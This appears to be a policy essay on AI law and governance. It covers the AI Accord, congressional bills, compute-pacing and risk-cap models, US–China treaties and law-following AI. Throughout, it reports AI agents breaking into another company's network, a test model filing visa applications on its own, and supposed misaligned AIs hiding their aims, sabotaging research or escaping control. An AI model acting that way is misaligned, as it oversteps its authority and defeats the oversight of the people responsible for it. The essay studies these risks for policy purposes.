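The Accord calls on companies to adopt four layers of checks, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists as controls on models during training and use, an internal team to verify that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said the companies would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

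These promises may still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If a developer skips the outside audit and its agent then damages a hospital's network, the hospital could cite the Accord as evidence that a careful developer would have had one. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an audit it never carried out might face a federal case. Both routes are slow, and the first is available only after someone has been harmed.

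The FTC investigation has the firmest legal basis of the responses in the table. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the accident may have made the investigation more urgent without causing it.

The task force has done less so far. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and one leader is designing a reporting system. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At its October meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120 days run out in February 2027.

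Some government control falls between binding and voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the pre-release reviews under the June executive order de facto licensing and notes that the administration had not published the framework behind them. Companies that have not seen the framework cannot easily challenge it.

The June order also does not fully fit the model in which accidents lead to law, because it came before the breach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the president was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. The government acted on a danger it expected, and after the breach it chose what the firm describes as a light approach.

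### Why had Congress not acted?

By 4 December, less than five months had passed since the breach. The 1938 drug law took eight months, so it was too early to conclude that Congress had failed to respond. By mid-September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, there were three stronger proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

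Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028, about 26 months after the breach. They would be useful if the decisive period begins in 2030, but too late if it begins in 2027.

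The president might not sign such a law. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects vetoes, the Senate filibuster and disagreement among Democrats to stop many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election cycle. House Democrats have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Compliance is voluntary for now, but the party will be able to issue subpoenas once it controls the committees in January. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

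Voters passed more than 40 binding ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such measures may protect a town's water or electricity and might slow AI a little, but they do not require developers to test their agents or report breaches. Public anger about AI can therefore produce law that does little about the accident that frightened people.

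The breach is also a mild test of the model, because nobody died. Some lawmakers might wait for a much worse accident, on the scale described in Anthropic's own draft bill. Under that bill, the government could ask a judge to block an AI model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has done harm on that scale. A judge could act on the risk before any damage occurred, but officials would have to persuade the judge without a comparable disaster to point to.

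### Does slow adoption leave time to learn?

Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known defenders of the view that society can adjust to AI as it goes along. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of without drastic policies. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. However quickly a new model appears, firms still have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If this takes decades, early accidents will happen while AI is doing only a small part of society's work, and lawmakers can correct their mistakes.

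The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that the argument from slow adoption does not cover misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can use it to attack the hospital on the day the system is released. For misuse, the paper relies on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay experts to find security flaws in schools and power grids, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

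They compare this with the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Society mostly responded with better software and faster repairs, and did not restrict who could use a computer. Tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them.

They would rather avoid what they call "extraordinary" intervention, which has three features: it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The June export order that took Anthropic's models off the market arguably had all three. They also doubt that such measures achieve much, since they think freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones.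 A restriction might then allow a few months to strengthen defences.

Accidents can produce bad law too. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. If Congress had passed the first draft within weeks of the bombing, it would have criminalised posting a good deal of ordinary chemistry online.

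But resilience depends on a kind of lawmaking that has been slow in 2026. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to act on the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at this. When they wrote in mid-2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which their critics also support. Their approach may require more government action than a ban would, though it places a smaller burden on any one company.

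### What if no warning comes?

The July breach also shows a limit of the argument from slow adoption, because the agents broke into another company during an internal test, without any customer having to adopt them. In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods would have prevented the breach, but that developers will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in control. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also propose standards for how these companies organise their safety work, which they regard as a key way to pace AI development.

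*If Anyone Builds It* is much more pessimistic, arguing that a superintelligence that wanted to take over would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, and would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to respond. Any accident that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and they may learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that society needs better AI as quickly as possible to defend itself.

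People may also get used to warnings. If an AI tries to escape in a laboratory and fails, the next attempt is less newsworthy, even if it comes closer to succeeding. And developers may not know what to fix. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and could redesign the capsule. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. A legislature can respond to a car crash by requiring seat belts, but after an AI accident there may be no comparable fix to require.

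A fast takeoff could by itself prevent early accidents from leading to law in time. If takeoff lasts six months and the first serious accident happens at the start, even a statute passed as quickly as the 1938 drug law would come two months too late. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for several accidents and several attempts at a law, provided that AI systems still made visible mistakes. The 2026 incidents are evidence that today's systems make such mistakes, but they don't show whether a more capable system would hide its aims, because a system that hid them well would not have produced an incident.

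Politicians may find the will to act without an accident. *Warning shots a theory*, a post written after the breach, argues that AI differs from dangers such as poisonous medicines, which politicians usually ignore until other people die, because a loss of control over AI might kill the politicians too. The post compares this with nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. This suggests that governments can recognize a danger early, but not that they will agree on law, since the attempt to put the bomb under international control failed. A commenter doubts that abstract reasoning will move most people and suggests vivid fictional scenarios, even a video game. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether researchers could stage controlled demonstrations convincing enough to serve as warnings.

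Even a strong public reaction needs a plan to act on. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people with a plan can direct the response to a crisis, even towards a target that did not cause it. Its example is the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials had already wanted to overthrow its government, which was part of the reason it happened. In 1937 the reformers' plan was a drug bill that had waited four years. If a worse AI accident happens in 2027, Congress will probably use one of the drafts it already has, so their authors have good reason to correct the 18-month delay now.

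## How much risk could law remove by slowing AI development?

The strongest bills in Congress as of December 2026 would have let the government block a dangerous model. The risk such a law would remove depends on how much time it gains before a rival country catches up, and on how people use that time.

Pacing means using rules to control when developers build AI above a given level of capability. In a letter published in July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on pacing. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways for the United States to start by pacing its own developers.

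### What would the extra time be for?

Slowing AI development could give safety researchers time to do more work before the most dangerous systems exist. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects this work to take longer than a few months because misaligned AI may hide its faults, so developers cannot count on noticing and fixing each one. He expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design.

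More capable AI could also help with the research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers would solve alignment in a decade without AI help, but he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, as capable as humans but faster, could do it in a few years. But the AIs would have to report their results honestly, and making AI honest is part of the alignment problem.

Courts, legislatures and regulators could also catch up during a delay. A one-year delay is about as long as California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force.

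The AI Futures Project argues that an extra month late in takeoff is worth more than an extra month early on. By then the systems are more dangerous, so rushing is riskier, and they can help more with alignment and governance. This is a problem for simple laws, because a rule that cuts research spending by a constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak.

Slowing down also carries risk. *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous system exists, from step risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger system. For example, a company that runs a misaligned model for two years instead of one gives it twice as long to escape. A pause stops step risk but not state risk, so a slowdown reduces total risk only if people learn enough while they wait.

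### Four ways to slow American companies

The simplest of the four proposals is a temporary pause. The government would order companies to stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap that could start with almost no preparation. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies could prepare training data for when the pause ends.

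A gentler rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In the group's example, companies would use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because many experiments involve both, so the group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then be giving competitors research it had paid for. But a company may not want to test a safety method on its best model if the published code would reveal how the model works. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

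*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps development on schedule, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the main simulation, taking compute only from customers cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lost 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. If the model is right, a law could remove a good deal of risk without delaying AI. But that depends on safety research being as productive as the model assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

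The AI Futures Project also suggests delaying companies' use of new models in their own research, for example by letting AI assist with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model would then have less opportunity to sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would probably get to use it before its developer relied on it for research. Unlike export controls and rules on public release, this rule would cover internal use. It should also appeal to people who doubt that takeoff will be fast. If progress is gradual, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so companies would lose little by waiting. If AI is improving itself rapidly, the rule would slow it a great deal. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research.

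The group would prefer a cap on risk, if a government could run one well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit. To show that it meets the limit, the company would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A cap on risk would reward precautions that a limit on development speed would not. For example, engineers might catch a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. Training the successor more slowly might help, but switching the model off until they understand the problem would help more, and would lower the company's assessed risk.

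The obvious weakness is that someone has to produce a numerical risk estimate. METR already assesses risk at several AI companies, but the report that the AI Futures Project cites gives no numerical estimates. Companies would also press assessors for favourable ones. A government could abuse the system by pressing assessors to fail a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. The administration's review of models in 2026 under criteria it had not published is a reason to take this danger seriously. Minimum compute shares are safer in this respect because they apply to every company equally and cheating is easier to prove.

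The forecasters agreed that strong pacing should begin by the time AI can replace human programmers, but disagreed about whether to begin at once. They all wanted to try a moderate version immediately, such as a safety share of 5–20%, and to choose auditors in advance. Waiting for a clear signal is risky because AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that the signal has come. Creating an agency that can compel audits may require an act of Congress, so even a rule meant for late in takeoff could need a statute well before then.

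### Is a cap of 1% a month low enough?

To show what a risk cap might achieve, the AI Futures Project imagines that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that a cap could reduce the risk to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If there are three leading companies, a 40% total risk averages roughly 1% per company per month.

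The arithmetic is right for a takeoff of about that length. If the risks are constant and independent, the chance that none of the three companies causes a takeover in a given month is 0.99³, or about 97%. After n months, the total risk is

1 − 0.99^(3n)

which reaches 40% after about 17 months. But the cap is supposed to make takeoff longer. If companies use their full allowance every month, a longer takeoff adds risk:

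| Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly cap that holds the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 40% | 1.0% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 years | 84% | 0.28% |
| 10 years | 97% | 0.14% |

A year's delay would turn an 18-month takeoff into one of 30 months. At 1% a month, the total risk would be 60%, and the cap would have to fall to 0.57% to keep it at 40%. The table may overstate the risk if the companies' risks are linked. If all three would fail together because they relied on the same flawed method, the risk over 30 months would be only 26%. The group also expects the early months to be safer than average, and would set the maximum for any one month above 1%. A legislature that copied that maximum into a statute without limiting the total could permit far more risk than it intended. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*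 that a budget for the whole takeoff would limit the total directly.

The group acknowledges that even 1% is an enormous risk to allow. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

All these inputs are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates of the initial risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10% for comparable outcomes. If the initial risk is 10%, a law could remove at most 10 percentage points, not 35.

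### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

A regulator might promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan, an economist, asks when both promises can hold, and finds that it depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. His model takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, including the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the one-year limit on delay, so its results cannot confirm those figures. It also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that companies comply.

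To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan supposes that the fall from 75% to 40% came from a one-year pause at the start of takeoff. This implies that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later risk. The model's risk ceiling is about 1.6% per company per month. Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If the companies devoted all their compute to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

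The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of allowed delay. Safety research can therefore be somewhat less productive than Gan assumes, but below 17.2/30, or about 57% of the assumed rate, no rule can keep both promises. At 69% or more, a fairly simple plan works, in which companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow their original schedule a year late. By then they have four times as much compute, so an eighth of it can do the capability research that would have taken half of the original amount, and the rest can go to more safety work. Between 57% and 69%, the model leaves unclear whether any rule can keep both promises.

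At the 69% level, the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But customers receive nothing until takeoff ends, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, another version of the plan would reduce that loss to 4.1% and also leave a risk of about 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore make pacing safer and reduce customers' losses.

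In the model's baseline, the best time to pause is the very beginning, which counts against the idea that late months are worth more. Knowledge gained early protects people from every later system, and the early systems are not very dangerous to keep around. From about month 16 of an 18-month takeoff, a pause with ordinary safety work does more harm than good. But the baseline assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout, whereas the AI Futures Project expects smarter AI to improve it. If its productivity triples during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time for a year-long pause moves to about month 9. Even then, waiting removes only about three percentage points more risk than pausing at once. A law that allows officials to act both early and late would be safer than one that relies on either theory.

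In the worst case, where safety research achieves nothing, slowing development raises the risk of catastrophe because dangerous systems exist for longer. Minimum compute shares raise it by 5.4 points, and a delay on research models (21 months in Gan's test) raises it by 16.8. If safety research were half as productive, a strict risk ceiling would delay AI by 25 months instead of 12. A government that sets a ceiling therefore does not know how long the delay will be. If it fixes compute shares instead, it can predict the delay better than the risk.

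*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a more general case, in which the regulator does not know what a company knows about its technology. The company cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. People can learn about the dangers by scaling the technology up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Of the rules that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would not later have reason to replace.

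This supports letting an agency revise a limit instead of writing it into a statute. But the proof assumes a regulator that shares society's goals and can change the limit as soon as it learns something. A real agency may have to consult companies for a year and then defend its decision in court, and a president may want the limit changed for reasons other than society's interests.

### How long can one country wait?

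A purely American slowdown can last only until China catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months.

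Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a six-month lead could take a year to close after the leader halts. A follower that copies the leader progresses quickly while there is a lot to copy, but slows down as the gap closes. For catching up to take a year, about 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying. Gan inferred that percentage from the AI Futures estimates rather than measuring it. If China got all its progress from its own research, an American halt would gain no more than the original six months.

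American AI companies cannot yet stop a foreign government from stealing their models, so racing to superhuman AI could give China the same system almost immediately. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might end up with a larger lead. China might also adopt similar limits for its own safety.

The best domestic rule may be different if China keeps racing regardless. When both countries in Gan's simulation race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. That rises to 97% if the leading country imposes a risk ceiling on its own companies, and to 87% if it delays the models they use for research. Both rules make the leader's systems safer when there is no rival, but they slow the leader most towards the end of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. A one-year pause with extra safety research lowers the global risk to 29%, and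 the best set of minimum compute shares lowers it to 41%.

Those two good results occur only if the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other country's AI. If the danger lasts until both finish, the pause leaves a 94% risk and the compute shares leave 86%, compared with 99% for an unrestricted race. The AI Futures Project considers a risk cap the best domestic rule if a government runs it well. Gan's simulation suggests that this may be true only while China is too far behind to exploit the cap.

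*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares how much time for safety work different levels of political will could provide. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team does the work inside a company that gives it little support, and under Plan E almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt estimates the chance of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

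Greenblatt nonetheless thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, given how likely each plan is and how much risk it leaves. A plan that would work well contributes little if it is very unlikely to happen, and under Plan E the main task is to create political will. Under Plans C and D, the leaders and staff of AI companies can make a real difference without waiting for a government to act.

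This is awkward for lawyers, because law has most of its effect in Plans A and B. But even a small increase in the odds of a treaty could reduce risk meaningfully. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 percentage points. Law could also help in the middle plans. For instance, a legal minimum on compute for safety research would give the small team in Plan D more than its managers wanted to provide.

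### What could a treaty add?

If the United States and China both slow down, neither has to end its slowdown after a year for fear of falling behind the other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a detailed scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its proposal, like Greenblatt's, is called Plan A. The governments make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each government regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing. Companies publish their AI research, which is meant to improve safety work and stop a few firms or officials from secretly controlling the systems' values.

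Supporters think inspectors could verify the deal because about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Supporters also expect a secret project on smuggled chips to fall behind open projects.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that counting chips may not be enough. Researchers might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and a rule requiring them to publish it would make it available to everyone. The commenter would prefer to restrict what researchers may share. Defenders of Plan A replied that it does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. In the United States,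 a ban on publication would also face First Amendment objections. Another commenter worried that either government could hide a project larger than any private group could build. If so, each side's inspectors would have to watch the other's government as closely as the companies.

Another danger is that compute builds up during the deal. Chip factories keep running, so if the deal collapses, the countries could start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. AI 2040 proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal began, which the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A country is unlikely to destroy its own data centres just as its rival starts to race, so the name presumably means that each would destroy the other's. Limiting the supply of chips instead would prevent the build-up. A commenter who favours this approach thinks it could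 gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving.

Growing compute can also undermine a treaty while both sides are still obeying it. In Gan's model of agreements, two countries pause their capability research but keep acquiring chips. A country that cheats later in the pause has more chips to cheat with, so its secret project catches up sooner. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. As the pause goes on, the other country therefore has less time to discover cheating and respond, and must spend more on monitoring. Eventually, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

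In the main example, cooperation can last for about 19 months. The result changes a lot with some assumptions and hardly at all with others:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
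| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Gan chose the values that each country places on safety, power and monitoring, so the months are not forecasts. A more dangerous race can make an agreement harder to enforce. If racing would probably kill everyone, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused, so its threat to resume racing will not deter the rival. When Gan used the simulation's own risk figures, cooperation could hold only between about month 6 and month 10.

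AI 2040 calls for a five-year pause, much longer than any entry in the table. A pause that long would need cheap and reliable monitoring, and probably limits on new chips, because more chips shorten the time to respond. AI 2040 estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. That risk, spread evenly over three companies and ten years, would be about 0.05% per company per month, a twentieth of the average in the domestic example.

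Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundred times below the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. A new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would be illegal. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check that nobody used them for banned training. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers.

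The United States and China would lead the agreement but need to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years. Existing AI services could continue, but Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though fewer than they see on the current path.

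Plan A would give up much less. Kokotajlo thinks that even today's AI, with no further development, would change society over twenty years as much as the internet did. In his scenario, which lets AI develop well beyond that, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who thinks alignment would probably succeed in ten years might prefer Plan A to a halt that could delay new medicines for decades, while someone who thinks it would probably fail has reason to prefer MIRI's agreement, if governments could enforce it.

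MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios: an international "off switch" followed by a halt, an American national project to build advanced AI first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It finds the risk acceptable only in the first. A president may find the national project more tempting than a treaty. A reader of *AI 2040* argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave them in private hands.

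Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. If slowing development at home gains only a year, negotiators will have to agree on inspections within that year or work out the terms in advance. Treaties can take far longer, as the convention on reactor safety did after Chernobyl.

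## What is law worth if people may lose control of AI systems?

Attempts to slow AI development may fail or end too soon, and companies may then build systems they cannot reliably control. A sceptic would say that law is useless from then on, because it changes behaviour by threatening sanctions, such as fines or prison, and threats work only if somebody can carry them out. A misaligned AI more capable than the state could stop anyone from fining it or switching it off, so it would have no reason to obey.

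In 1832 the English jurist John Austin described laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by the power to punish. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers how a state might apply this idea to AI agents, for example by confiscating their assets, altering them or destroying them. Kolt gives three reasons such sanctions may fail. Developers may not want to build agents that can be punished by losing business. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. And an agent may not care about the threat, because its motives may be unlike those of a person or a company.

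If the sceptic is right, a law that punishes an AI system after it has escaped is useless. The useful laws are those that apply earlier, to people courts can still reach. Before anyone loses control of an AI system, a state can fine a developer for skipping a security test, block a delivery of chips, or slow development.

Early law can still have effects after people lose control. A rule that binds developers today helps determine how they design a system, and the system may keep that design once nobody can correct it. People also obey rules for reasons other than fear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people treat a rule as a standard for judging their own conduct and other people's. An AI with this attitude would obey the law even if nobody could punish it.

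The sceptic also assumes an AI stronger than the state, whereas people could still shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Can developers build agents that refuse to break the law?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for only within the limits of the law. It focuses mainly on the risk that a government's AI will carry out illegal orders, but the same design might also restrain a misaligned agent, since most ways of seizing power involve crimes such as hacking, fraud or killing.

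The agents would not have to follow every law. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise core parts of constitutional and criminal law, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1* refers to a defined set of rules made by people. O'Keefe added in the comments that following all laws seemed hard and unnecessary.

Older proposals had programmers translate each law into computer code, which is nearly impossible for a word like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. An agent asked to copy a competitor's customer list would look up the law on unauthorised access, check whether its employer had permission, and refuse if the employer clearly did not. In a hard case it could consult a lawyer. Under O'Keefe's original definition, the agent assumes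 the law applies to it as it would to a person, so it does not have to wait for a court to decide whether an AI can commit a crime.

Under the proposal, a legislature would place legal duties on the agents themselves and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea of an agent with its own duties comes from ordinary agency law, under which an accountant who falsifies the books on a manager's orders has still committed fraud. But the requirement on developers answers the sceptic, because a regulator can test an agent before release and punish the company if the agent fails. O'Keefe and colleagues also support holding the people behind an agent liable, but note that legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from such claims.

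More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus. A commenter on O'Keefe's post objected that an AI that does what people want will already follow any law that is obviously good in all circumstances, so the question is whether law describes what people want better than the alternatives do. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives.

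Both sides of that exchange assume that the agent adopts whatever standard its developers choose. But if training can give an agent the wrong aims, it can also fail to make the agent respect the law. The value of law-following training then depends on whether the two failures occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of agents end up with dangerous aims and that law-following training fails in 20%. If the failures are unrelated, only 2% of agents have dangerous aims and no respect for the law. But if whatever corrupts an agent's aims also corrupts its respect for the law, the training restrains none of the dangerous agents and the figure stays at 10%.

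### Could AI agents also follow treaties?

A post in O'Keefe's series *Law-Following AI* describes how lawless AI agents undermine stabilising agreements. Law-following agents might strengthen them. If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, and both governments' agents treated the treaty as binding, an official who wanted to cheat could not use those agents to design the banned run or hide the chips from inspectors. The official would need human engineers, who are slower and might reveal the plan.

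For treaty-following AI agents to work, each government would have to check the other's agents. That is harder than counting chips, because a government could show inspectors the agents that follow the treaty and keep a copy without the treaty rules. The two sides would also need a tribunal to settle what the treaty means, or each side's agents might adopt the reading that suits their own government. The design makes it harder for governments to cheat, but it does not restrain an AI that obeys neither the treaty nor its government.

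### What else can engineers borrow from law?

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose a wider field of research called legal alignment. It uses law in the design of the AI system itself, whereas regulation puts duties on companies. They describe three ways to do this, using law's rules, its methods of interpretation and its institutions.

Legal rules can specify what an AI system should and should not do, as in law-following AI. Designers then have to choose whose law applies when, for instance, a French company runs an agent on servers in Virginia to sell goods to a customer in Brazil. They also have to decide which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, and how certain the system must be that an action is legal.

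Methods of legal interpretation can help when instructions to AI systems are vague. AI companies write principles for their models, and a principle such as "uphold fairness" can be read in many ways. Judges have interpreted vague wording for centuries by comparing new cases with old ones and applying agreed rules for reading a text. Researchers have begun to test whether such rules can resolve ambiguities in the principles used to train AI models.

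Legal institutions offer models for relations between people and AI. Agency law, for example, covers when an employee must ask the employer for clarification and when the employee may delegate a task. The same questions arise when an AI agent with a €10,000 budget could hire a second agent to negotiate for it. Shareholders' rights to information and control might similarly suggest ways for people to supervise a system whose work they cannot follow in detail.

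Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum that complements other safety work. One advantage is legitimacy, because in a democracy legislatures make law in public and voters can replace the legislators, whereas company employees write most of the principles that guide AI today. Companies also differ in how firmly they require their models to obey the law. OpenAI's specification requires its models to comply with applicable laws, while Kolt notes that Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models does not include legal compliance among its hard constraints. Anthropic's chief executive has said that all models could in principle be required to start from a common section that takes precedence, and Kolt suggests that this section could be law.

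Engineers can build law into a model through its training data, its written principles and the instructions it receives when it runs. They can also enforce law from outside the model, for example with a separate filter that blocks bank transfers that look illegal, or refuses access to medical records without the approval a human would need. These barriers do not depend on the model's motives, so they could work even if its training failed, as long as the model cannot get round them.

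### Do current models obey the law?

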